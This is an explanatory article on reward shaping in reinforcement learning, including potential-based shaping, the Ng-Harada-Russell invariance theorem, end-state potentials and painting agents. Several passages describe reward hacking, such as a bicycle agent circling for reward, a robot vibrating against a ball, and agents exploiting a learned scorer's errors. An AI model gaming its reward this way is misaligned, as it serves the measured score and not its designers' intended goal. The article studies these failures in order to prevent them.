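# Rewarding the change in a learned score: potential-based shaping and reward hacking

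## Background: rewards, scores and the first shaping failures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks, the reward that matters comes only with success, so an agent that has never succeeded has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. One version scores how far the agent is from its target and, at each step, gives it a reward equal to the drop in that score. The score can be a plain distance that a programmer defines, or it can come from a trained model. A model's score will be wrong in places, and an agent that maximises reward may find those places.

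### One task with one reward

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a nine-by-nine grid, and the goal is in the top-right corner. The agent's state, s, is the cell it occupies. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt. Every other move gives a reward of 0. This is the task reward, which defines what the designer wants but gives no guidance on how to achieve it.

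A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy from the start produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, that with γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. These delays correspond to the shortest route on the grid, which takes sixteen moves, and a route with one two-move detour. Discounting alone therefore makes the shortest route best, even though the task reward does not depend on speed. With γ = 1 the two routes would tie.

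A reward this rare is a sparse reward. At first the agent moves more or less at random. The grid has 12,870 shortest routes to the goal, out of more than four billion possible sequences of sixteen moves, so a random sequence follows one of them about once in 330,000 tries. An agent that wanders for longer will eventually reach the goal on a grid this small, but until then every attempt returns 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one attempt to another. When it does succeed, after several hundred moves, it still has to work out which of them helped.

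In harder tasks, an agent may never reach the goal by chance. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Each attempt lasted 280 or 500 steps, and the arm received no reward until the object was in place. Runs that reached the goal by accident soon settled on the best policy. Many others never reached it, and their return was still zero when training ended.

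### The score and its sign

The agent has no signal that it is getting closer to the target, and a score supplies one. The score L(s) measures how far state s is from the target, so lower is closer. On the grid, an obvious choice is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. It is 16 at the start and 0 at the goal.

Most of the theory uses the opposite sign, with a potential Φ(s) that is higher for better states. From here on, Φ = −L, so the potential rises from −16 at the start to 0 at the goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses this potential, the negative Manhattan distance to the goal, to speed up the training of simulated people who walk a grid and earn reward only at their goal cell.

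The score-change reward for a step from state s to state s' is

r = L(s) − L(s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent receives a reward of +1 for a move toward the goal, −1 for a move away, and 0 for bumping into the wall. It now gets usable feedback from its first move onward.

Potential-based shaping adds a discount factor to this formula, giving γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The two formulas are the same when γ = 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form to a task reward preserves the optimal policy for any potential Φ, a property called policy invariance.

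Counting grid cells doesn't require a trained model, but no formula gives the distance between a half-finished painting and its subject, or between a half-finished argument and a correct answer. For such tasks, designers train a model, called the learned scorer, to output L or Φ. Hand-written scores have errors too. If a wall with a pocket in it stands between the agent and the goal, the Manhattan distance keeps falling as the agent walks into the dead end.

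### Paying for the level or for the change

A designer who has a score can reward the agent at every step for its level, meaning how close the agent is to the goal now, or for its change. These two rewards can lead to very different behaviour. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), which compares them on a running humanoid robot, points out that any reward for a state's level can serve as a potential, so a designer who has the first kind of reward can build the second from it.

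Suppose that the grid gives, on top of the task reward, a closeness bonus of 1 − L/16 for the cell the agent is in after each move. An agent beside the goal, where L = 1, can step into the goal, collect a bonus of 1 and the task reward of 1, and end the episode. It can also push against the outer wall, stay where it is, and collect 15/16 at every step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, staying has a discounted return of about 94, compared with 2 for entering the goal, so the best policy under this reward is to walk up to the goal and never enter it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models generate, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and delayed endings.

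Flipping the sign does not fix this. A penalty of L after every move makes the agent hurry, which looks like an improvement, but it can also make failing better than reaching the goal. Suppose a pit next to the start ends the episode with no reward. Ignoring discounting, the direct walk to the goal incurs penalties of 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120, offset by a reward of 1 on arrival, for a net penalty of 119. Jumping into the pit incurs a penalty of only 15. Because every additional move adds a penalty, the agent does best to end the episode immediately.

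The score-change reward has neither defect here. The agent gets 0 per step for waiting beside the goal, 1 for entering the pit, because the way in includes a single cell of progress, and a total of 16 plus the task reward for walking to the goal.

Müller and Kudenko ran the same comparison with a learned scorer. They gave a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, pairs of camera images and a short description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a scorer on the answers. One group of agents received the scorer's output at each step on top of the sparse task reward, following an earlier method called RL-VLM-F. Another group received the task reward plus the change in the scorer's output, in the potential-based form. On two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave, the groups did about equally well. On three others (a button,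 a stove burner and a light switch), rewarding the scorer's output itself hindered learning a good policy, while rewarding the change still did better than the task reward alone.

The remaining two tasks, a drawer and a door, are more interesting because the vision-language model was close to useless on them. It picked the right picture 47.7 and 48.5 percent of the time, while always naming the first picture would have scored 49.5 percent. Müller and Kudenko report that the change-based agents still did no worse than agents with only the task reward, in contrast to the level-based agents. The evidence is limited, since they were testing their own change-based method with five training runs per setting. Still, the grid would lead one to expect a result in this direction, because an agent rewarded for the level keeps collecting mistaken reward at every step it stays near an error.

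### The bicycle

Rewarding change can also go wrong, as it did in one of the best-known early experiments. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both at once, because it couldn't reach the goal if it fell over. To help it learn, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal.

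Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They explained that they "did not punish it for driving away" from the goal, a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle earned reward on the half of each lap when it was heading for the goal and received no penalty on the half when it was heading away. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function was rewarding this behaviour.

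Klassen reduces the case to a short row of cells in which each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the agent also receives 3 for each step to the right, it gains a net 1 every time it steps right and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Klassen fixes this by subtracting 3 for each step to the left, which happens automatically when the added reward is the change in a potential.

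Later retellings have changed the story. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the bicycle riding in small circles near the goal and earning endless reward for being close to it. That failure would come from rewarding the level, as with the agent that waits beside the goal cell. In the original account, the bicycle circled its starting point because the reward for change counted gains and ignored losses. The difference matters because the two mistakes need different fixes.

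### The soccer robot

In the second case, a designer rewards a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, and the robot learns to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Forbes and colleagues credit the story to Ng, Harada and Russell. It is best taken as an illustration, because it comes with none of the measurements that make the bicycle case checkable.

As an illustration it works well. If every new contact pays and losing contact costs nothing, then the way to earn the most is to make and break contact as fast as the motors allow. Write it as a score, with L = 0 when the robot touches the ball and L = 1 when it does not, and the vibrating robot turns out to be the bicycle again on a smaller scale: paid on the way in, free on the way out. A score-change reward would take back at each separation what it had paid at the contact before, and vibrating would earn nothing. (It would still not teach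 anyone to play soccer. A robot that rests its foot on the ball has the best score there is.)

Another simulated soccer project limited the problem by keeping the helper rewards small. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, bred a team of simulated players for the RoboCup-98 tournament by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs and keeps the ones that perform well. In a longer version of the paper, they describe scoring even once as a needle-in-a-haystack search, which is the sparse-reward problem. So they gave credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. They scaled the first credit to at most a thousandth of a point and the second to at most a hundredth, against a full point or more for goals and wins, so that the small credits stopped mattering once a team could score. The team finished mid-table with one win, one loss and one draw. At that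 scale, even badly designed helper rewards could do little harm to a team that had learned to score. The scaling gives less protection to a team that is still learning to score and needs the helper rewards.

Ng, Harada and Russell asked what form a helper reward must have to be harmless at any size. They traced several well-known "bugs" of reward shaping to rewards that were not differences of a potential. Such failures are now called reward hacking, which means obtaining high measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal.

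### Added to a task reward, or the whole of it

Suppose the grid now has a learned scorer that is right almost everywhere but makes one bad error. It outputs L = −4 for the bottom-right corner, as though that cell were closer to the target than the target itself.

In the first case, the agent's only reward is the change in score, with no discounting. Walking to the goal lowers L from 16 to 0, for a total reward of 16. Walking to the wrong corner lowers L from 16 to −4, for a total reward of 20. The optimal policy is therefore to go to the wrong corner and stay there, and a better learning algorithm will only find that policy more reliably. No other reward offsets the scorer's errors, so they are part of what the agent optimises.

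Suppose the agent also receives the task reward of 1 at the true goal, and we add the score changes in the potential-based form. The scorer makes the same error, which may well send the agent to the wrong corner many times early in training, but the error cannot make that corner the best place to end up. Plain addition would not be enough to ensure this, because the corner would still earn 20 and the goal only 16 + 1. The potential-based form has to take back the surplus through the factor γ and its treatment of the end of an episode.

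Müller and Kudenko rely on this difference when they choose a small vision-language model that needs little compute as their scorer. They argue that a scorer used directly as the reward must match the real task closely, whereas errors in a potential slow learning but don't change the optimal policy. This approach requires a task reward that can be trusted. A simulator can check whether the microwave door is open, but there may be no such check for a painted likeness, and then the agent's only reward is the change in the learned score.

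## What score-change rewards add up to

When the change in a learned score is an agent's only reward, the agent maximises the discounted sum of those changes. That sum depends on whether the discount factor γ is below 1 and whether γ also appears inside the difference. These choices determine whether the agent does best by ending in the best-scoring state, whether it also gains by reaching good scores early, or whether all its options are worth the same.

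### Without discounting, only the end state counts

Take an episode of T steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With γ = 1 its return is

[L(s₀) − L(s₁)] + [L(s₁) − L(s₂)] + … + [L(s_(T−1)) − L(s_T)] = L(s₀) − L(s_T).

When the rewards are added up, every score between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels, which is known as telescoping. On the nine-by-nine grid, going from the start to the goal earns 16 whether the agent takes sixteen moves or sixty. Since the agent cannot change where it starts, it can raise the return only by ending in a state with a lower score, and that score may be wrong.

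Loops earn nothing under this sum, unlike under the bicycle's gains-only reward. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) calculate that a gains-only reward gives a closed loop half of the potential's total up-and-down movement around it, which is more than zero unless the potential is flat. In their example, an agent on a grid shuttles between two neighbouring cells, taking six actions per round trip because it has to turn around. With γ = 0.99, shuttling forever earns a discounted return of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

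*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the undiscounted sum to train agents that work through a series of images with tools such as text recognition. The potential is roughly the share of a task's subgoals for which a rule-based checker has found valid evidence. After each action, the agent receives the change in this share, minus a fixed penalty for errors. For comparison, the paper also trains agents on the level of the potential, under which a subgoal completed at step 3 of a 20-step episode would be rewarded 18 times. On 500 test episodes, the agents rewarded for change had a 3.2 percentage point higher rate of completing tasks with every subgoal verified, a modest gain in the expected direction.

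If only the end state counts, a designer could give the whole reward, L(s₀) − L(s_T), once at the end without changing any policy's return. The advantage of rewarding each step is earlier feedback. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, relies on this. It adds changes in progress to a reward for the final outcome and sets γ = 1, so an attempt's total depends only on the outcome and on its first and last progress values. But each turn's credit counts only the progress made from that turn onward, so it differs from the next turn's credit by exactly the progress made in that turn, even when every attempt succeeds.

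### Discounting also pays for the states along the way

With γ below 1, the terms no longer cancel exactly. Consider the potential of some state s_t in the middle of an episode. The step into s_t adds Φ(s_t) with weight γ^(t−1), and the step out of it subtracts Φ(s_t) with the smaller weight γ^t. That leaves (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) times the potential. The first state has only a step out and the last has only a step in, so the return is

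G = γ^(T−1)Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2)Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term in brackets includes every state between the start and the end, with more weight on earlier states. A high potential early in the episode therefore earns extra reward, even if it doesn't improve the end state.

This can reverse the ranking of two paths. Both of these take three steps:

| Path | Φ(s₀) | Φ(s₁) | Φ(s₂) | Φ(s₃) | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
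|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.972 |

The late path ends in a better state, so it earns more total reward without discounting. With γ = 0.9, it earns less than the early path, because its one reward of 1.2 arrives on the third step, where the weight of 0.81 reduces it to 0.972. In terms of the formula, the early path gets 0.81 for its end state and 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 for the two states along the way, for a total of 1. The late path earns more again once γ rises above about 0.913.

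The weights on Φ(s₁) to Φ(s_T) always add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the potentials the agent passes through, minus the potential it started from. The end state's weight, γ^(T−1), is the weight it would get if the agent stayed there forever and received (1 − γ)Φ at each step. A discounted score-change reward therefore rewards the level of the score, as the closeness bonus on the grid does, but the end state's potential still counts for all the steps after the episode ends. An agent beside the goal has no reason to wait there, because entering the goal gives it the higher potential for all later steps.

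With discounting, an agent can earn a little reward by looping. If γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at a potential of 0 and alternates forever between 0 and 1 collects about 0.53 in total, whereas it would earn nothing from each loop without discounting. The agent would still do better to stop at the higher state, for a total of 1.

The end state matters less in longer episodes. With γ = 0.99, its score is discounted to 37 percent of its full value after 100 steps and to about 0.004 percent after 1,000, as seen from the start. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses score changes to train an agent that edits summaries of the shape of data, acknowledges that the sum does not telescope exactly under discounting. It suggests giving a single reward at the end instead, or adding a reward in the potential-based form if the agent needs feedback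 sooner. It matters that the potential-based reward is added to another reward rather than used alone.

### With γ inside the difference, the whole path cancels

Potential-based shaping pays γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The extra γ repairs the cancellation: the step into s_t now adds its potential with weight γ × γ^(t−1) = γ^t, and the step out subtracts it with the same weight. Each step takes back what the previous one added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains it. What remains is

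γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, and every policy has the return −Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves this and its converse, that if a bounded reward gives the same return to all endless paths from the same starting state, it must be the discounted difference of some bounded potential. The paper compares this to energy in physics. The energy needed to lift a stone against gravity depends on the starting and ending heights, not on the route. With discounting, two finite paths with the same start and end must also have the same number of steps for their returns to match.

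Suppose an agent on the grid, with γ = 0.99, pushes against the wall in its starting corner forever. It never gets closer to the goal, yet each push gives a reward of (0.99 − 1) × (−16) = 0.16, and the discounted total is 16. An agent that walks straight to the goal also gets 16, as does one that wanders without ever arriving. Used alone, this form of reward therefore gives the agent no reason to choose one behaviour over another. When it is added to a task reward, the same property produces policy invariance, given the right treatment of end states.

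Individual steps of a loop can earn positive shaping reward, as the pushes against the wall do, but the agent cannot raise its total return by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes this point to correct the common statement that a loop generates no shaping reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the potential-based reward into two parts, which shows how it relates to the plain score change:

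γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The term in square brackets is the reward for progress. The other term lowers the reward according to the new state's potential, or raises it if that potential is negative. This exactly cancels the extra reward that discounting would otherwise give to states along the way.

The offset works only if the return uses the same γ. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. If the rewards are summed without discounting, an agent that idles at the start until the 324-step limit collects 3.24 from the level part. A successful 20-step episode collects only about 0.1 from it, plus 1 for progress and a task reward of about 0.94. A designer who judged training runs by this plain sum would rate the idle agent higher. Including γ in the difference without discounting the return penalises high potentials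 at every step. The opposite mismatch, discounting the return but leaving γ out of the difference, favours early high scores.

*Tev* (2026), a project that trains agents on long tasks with a final automatic check, rewards changes in a potential but deliberately gives up policy invariance so that a failed attempt that made progress earns more than one that got nowhere. The potential reaches 1 exactly when the final check passes, and every passing attempt scores higher than every failed one.

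### Learning to Paint

In 2019, two research groups rewarded painting agents with only the plain change in score. One group, Huang, Heng and Zhou, described its agent in *Learning to Paint With Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each decision, the agent sees a target picture and the current canvas and chooses the next five strokes, so a 200-stroke portrait takes 40 decisions. Thirteen numbers describe each stroke: the three points that define its curve, the thickness and transparency at both ends, and the colour. After each decision, the agent receives L_t − L_(t+1), the fall in L, a learned score of how much the canvas differs from the target.

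The score comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell genuine examples from imitations. Here each example is a pair of images. A genuine pair consists of two copies of the target, and an imitation consists of the agent's painting and its target. Training adjusts the discriminator D to make the gap between its average outputs as large as possible:

average D(target, target) − average D(painting, target).

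Without some restriction, the network could widen this gap endlessly just by scaling up its outputs. Huang, Heng and Zhou therefore use WGAN-GP, which penalises the network when its output changes too steeply as the images change. If the slope stays within the limit, the largest possible gap measures the distance between the collection of paintings and the collection of genuine pairs, defined as the least total change needed to turn one into the other.

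A higher discriminator output D means a better likeness, so L must use D with a minus sign. *Content Masked Loss* (Schaldenbrand and Oh, 2021), a follow-up for a painting robot, uses L = 1 − D. The agent and the discriminator train in alternation, so L keeps changing, while the sums above assume a fixed score. Bahrpeyma discusses this problem for potential-based shaping. If a program scores both states of a stored step with the current scorer, the terms still cancel, but the agent faces a new objective after every scorer update. If the program combines an old score for one state with a new score for the other, the terms no longer cancel.

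Huang and colleagues compared the discriminator with the squared pixel difference between canvas and target as a reward. On portraits of celebrities, agents trained with the discriminator produced richer textures and also had a smaller pixel difference on new images than agents trained on pixel difference itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that the discriminator better measures the difference between paintings and real images. The lower pixel difference supports only the narrower claim that the discriminator was a better reward to learn from, because that comparison relies on pixel difference as the measure of quality.

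Their stated aim was for the agent to maximise its cumulative reward over the whole painting rather than the gain from the current stroke. Without discounting, the reward would match that aim exactly. But they discount by 0.95 per stroke, or about 0.77 per decision. In the return calculated from the blank canvas, the first three canvases therefore carry just over half of the weight, and the finished painting carries about one part in 22,000. The agent still has reason to choose its last strokes well, because it maximises the return again from each new canvas, and by then the end is near. But discounting discourages it from lowering the score now to raise it later. A decision that worsens the score by 1 now is only worthwhile if it improves the score by 13 or more ten decisions later.

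The agent still painted well, and its results have held up against much newer systems. *Paint What You See* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 general-purpose multimodal models on copying pictures stroke by stroke, with the 2019 painting method as a reference. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, a blank canvas scores 0.446. The best of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.535, about the same as filling the canvas with the target's average colour. The 2019 method scored 0.665 with a comparable number of strokes and 0.715 with a longer run. It was trained only for this task, so the comparison is better evidence that precise brushwork is difficult than that the reward is effective.

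Other painting systems also reward changes in a score. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes a collage agent whose reward for each piece it pastes is the change in a discriminator's score, minus a small penalty per step so that it uses few pieces. *CANVAS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cancellation, without any training, to help a language model choose strokes while it writes the code for a drawing. It credits each stroke only with the change it makes in a visual quality score. Crediting each stroke with the quality of the whole canvas would favour drawings with more strokes.

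Schaldenbrand and Oh tried scoring the canvas by comparing its features with the target's, using an image-recognition network trained on photographs, but their agent produced blank canvases whatever settings they tried. A canvas with a few strokes on it is so unlike a photograph that the network's features for it seemed random. The agent probably left the canvas blank because doing so earns exactly 0 under a score-change reward, while first strokes that lower the score earn a negative reward.

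### SPIRAL++

Mellor, Park and colleagues (2019) arrived at the same reward independently in *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL*. Their system, SPIRAL++, controls a painting program. Some of its agents copy a target, while others paint original faces and receive rewards from a discriminator that compares finished paintings with photographs. The original SPIRAL of 2018 rewarded its agents only once, for the finished canvas, and its published results went no further than 20 steps. SPIRAL++ runs the discriminator after every step and uses the improvement in its score as the reward.

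In long episodes, agents that received a reward only at the end learned to act meaningfully only in the last 15 to 60 steps, however long the episode was. With the score-change reward, agents made use of up to 1,000 steps. Mellor and colleagues show a 199-step episode in which an agent without the score-change reward spent its first 156 actions on brightly coloured strokes that it later painted over, then drew a rough face with the remaining 43.

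With γ = 1, rewarding each change in score would rank finished paintings in the same order as rewarding only the final score, because the changes add up to the final score minus the score of the blank canvas. The step-by-step reward could then help the agent learn without changing which painting is best. Mellor and colleagues note that their formula has no γ inside the difference, and that it leads to the same optimal policies as the end-of-episode reward if γ equals 1.

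Mellor and colleagues then departed from that condition. They used γ = 1 for short episodes, but got their best results in long ones with values from 0 to 0.99. Even γ = 0 worked, although the agent then considers only the immediate improvement from its next action. They infer that the discriminator's score must improve fairly steadily, on average, from a blank canvas to a finished picture. If so, the agent rarely has to make the picture worse before it can improve it.

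The extra reward for good early states is visible in the paintings. Agents with γ below 1 painted the eyes, nose and mouth in the first few steps of a long episode and refined them afterwards. Mellor and colleagues attribute this to the discount, which gives the agent a reason to keep its unfinished canvases believable. The discount therefore changed what the agents were optimising, and the researchers liked the result. The experiments are good evidence that score changes make long episodes learnable. But the researchers had no separate task reward and describe their findings as mostly qualitative, so we can't tell how much final quality, if any, the agents gave up for better-looking early stages.

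Mellor and colleagues also identified a weakness in the discriminator used for copying. A genuine pair is two copies of the target, and an imitation pair is the target and a painting, so the discriminator can separate them perfectly by checking whether the two images match pixel for pixel. Even a very good painting fails this test, so a discriminator that relies on it gives the agent little help in getting closer to the target. Learning to Paint used the same kind of pairs, but its limit on the slope of the discriminator's score should soften the problem, because a nearly perfect copy must score nearly as well as a perfect one.

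Their fix is to hide parts of the images. The discriminator receives one half of the target, say the left, together with the right half of either the target or the painting. It has to classify whether the two halves come from the same image, and since they show different parts of the picture, comparing pixels no longer works. Agents trained this way copied the content of a photograph more than its exact pixels. For example, when the person in the photograph had a wide smile, the agents painted the mouth open wider.

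## When adding score changes leaves the best policy unchanged

The reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives every endless path from a given state the same return, so adding it to a task reward cannot change which path is best. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem makes this precise. Much of the later work concerns the theorem's conditions, which are easy to break without noticing.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, which are environments where the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. Such an environment M has a finite set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor γ and a task reward R(s, a, s'). Let M' be the same environment with the reward R + F, where F(s, a, s') is some added reward. In the definition that Klassen gives, F is potential-based if there is a function Φ of the state such that

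F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every action and every pair of states, leaving aside steps out of an end state. If F is potential-based, every optimal policy in M' is also optimal in M, and every optimal policy in M is also optimal in M'. If F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which the optimum changes.

The theorem holds even if Φ assigns a random number to each state or is the output of a badly trained scorer. When γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state and that Φ is 0 there.

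The proof that the potential-based form is sufficient takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of an action, meaning the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')].

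Here E averages over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

Φ(s') can move inside the maximum because it is the same number for every next action. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are exactly F, so the quantity Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of M'. That equation has only one solution, and therefore

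Q*(s, a) in M' = Q*(s, a) in M − Φ(s).

Shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen points out. A policy whose return is 0.02 below the optimum in M is also 0.02 below the optimum in M'.

### Two actions and an arbitrary potential

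Suppose γ = 0.9 and the only task reward is 1 for entering the goal. From state s, action a leads to cell x, which is next to the goal. Action b leads to cell y, from which the agent must go through x to reach the goal. Action a is worth 0.90 because the reward arrives on the second step, and action b is worth 0.81 because it arrives on the third.

Now give the states absurd potentials: 5 for s, −3 for x, 40 for y and 0 for the goal. These are the rewards on each step, including the task reward:

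| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: s, x, goal | −7.7 | 4 | – | −4.10 |
| b: s, y, x, goal | 31 | −42.7 | 4 | −4.19 |

The totals are 0.90 − 5 for a and 0.81 − 5 for b, as the identity implies. Action a is still better by 0.09, although b's first step gives 38.7 more reward. The step out of y cancels that whole advantage, but an agent that has not yet learned about that step will prefer b.

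### Why other added rewards can change the optimum

The simplest argument for necessity applies to a task without discounting. Parr (2024) observes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that the added reward must sum to zero around every loop, because otherwise an agent could keep collecting the surplus, as the bicycle agent did. A reward that sums to zero around every loop is a difference of potentials.

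With discounting, a small environment is enough to show that any other added reward can change the best policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build one modelled on Ng, Harada and Russell's proof. From state 1, one action leads directly to state 3, and another leads there through state 2. The agent then stays in state 3, where we can assume it earns nothing more.

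The added reward is F(1, 3) on the direct route and F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) on the detour. These are equal if F is potential-based. If it isn't, some choice of three states makes them differ. Let Δ be the detour's added reward minus the direct route's, and let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct step and 0 for every other step. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 under the task reward alone, and the detour is better by Δ/2 once F is added. If Δ is negative, the detour is better under the task reward alone, and the direct route is better once F is added.

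The plain score change Φ(s') − Φ(s) fails this test. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the three states have potentials 0, 10 and 0. The detour earns 10 and then loses 10 one step later, for a discounted total of 10 − 9 = 1, while the direct route earns 0. If the task reward is 0.5 for the direct route, adding the score change makes the detour optimal. With γΦ(s') − Φ(s) instead, the detour earns 9 and then loses 10 one step later, for a discounted total of 9 − 9 = 0, and the direct route stays optimal.

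Ng, Harada and Russell qualify the necessity half by saying that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Their counterexample uses an environment chosen to fit a given F, so a designer who already knows the environment can safely use some bonuses that aren't potential-based. If the best action in every state beats the next best by at least 0.09, any bonus that shifts optimal action values by at most 0.04 leaves the best policy unchanged. Andre and Teller relied on an informal version of this reasoning when they gave tiny credits for kicking the ball.

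A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find other safe rewards. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that, in an endless discounted task, an added reward is harmless if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. But a designer who needs reinforcement learning usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, and the potential-based form is safe whatever they are.

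In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a controller that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They prove that a bonus for an action can change the optimal policy. For instance, a bonus for checking can favour unnecessary checks. They therefore reward only the quality of the final result.

### The discount factor inside the difference

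Grześ gives another proof of sufficiency that makes the role of γ easier to see. It uses the expected number of times a policy leaves each state, with later departures weighted by powers of γ. For any state, this count equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the weighted count of steps into it. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s) for each step into s and subtracts Φ(s) for each step out. Summed over all states, these terms cancel except for minus the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence.

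Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave γ out of the difference. With γ = 0.99 and potentials between 0 and 1, the omission adds at most 0.01 per step, but over an endless episode the discounted total can reach 1, as much as the reward for success in many tasks.

### The potential of an end state must be zero

In an episode that ends after N steps, potential-based shaping changes the return by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence s₀, but its actions determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ therefore requires Φ(s_N) = 0 for the state where the episode ends.

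His counterexample has two end states. Entering the first gives a task reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0, the agent gets a total of 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The first is then the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both end states' potentials to zero makes the second the better choice again.

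In an earlier thesis, Grześ had proposed a different fix: giving no shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the return still includes γ^(N−1) times the potential of the state before the end, and the agent can choose that state too. The final step must still receive its shaping reward, with the potential of the state it enters set to 0, so that the reward cancels this term.

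This can produce strange-looking rewards. On the nine-by-nine grid, the potential is −16 at the start, and a pit next to the start ends the episode. The rule gives the pit a potential of 0, like the goal, so jumping into it immediately earns a shaping reward of 16. But walking to the goal also earns a discounted shaping total of 16, plus the task reward, so the goal is still better by exactly the value of the task reward. Leaving the pit at its natural potential of −15 would discourage the jump and might work well here, but it would add a preference that the task reward does not contain. If stopping early were sometimes the right choice, the agent could learn to avoid it.

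A learned scorer will not output zero at the end of every episode, so the program has to set the final score to zero. A progress model that outputs 0.95 just before a robot finishes would ordinarily output about 1 at completion. With the final score set to zero and γ = 1, the last step earns 1 for success minus 0.95, or 0.05. Failing from the same state earns −0.95, so success still earns 1 more than failure.

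Giving all end states the same nonzero potential is safe only without discounting. With γ below 1, a shared potential C adds γ^N C to the return of an episode that ends after N steps, which favours early endings if C is positive and late endings if C is negative.

When a time limit is part of the task, as in a game that ends after ninety minutes, the agent can earn nothing after the cut-off. The potential at the cut-off must therefore be zero, even if the same state has a nonzero potential earlier in an episode. Yi and Song prove invariance for such tasks with a separate potential for each time step and a final potential of zero.

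A programmer may also stop an episode to start a new one, even though the task would continue. Many learning algorithms then add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned from the last state onward. Under shaping, that estimate contains −Φ(s_N), which, once discounted, cancels the leftover γ^N Φ(s_N) in the return. Setting the potential to zero would therefore introduce an error. Grześ sets it to zero for every kind of ending because he also assigns the last state a value of zero. The last state's potential should be set to zero only when its value estimate is also set to zero.

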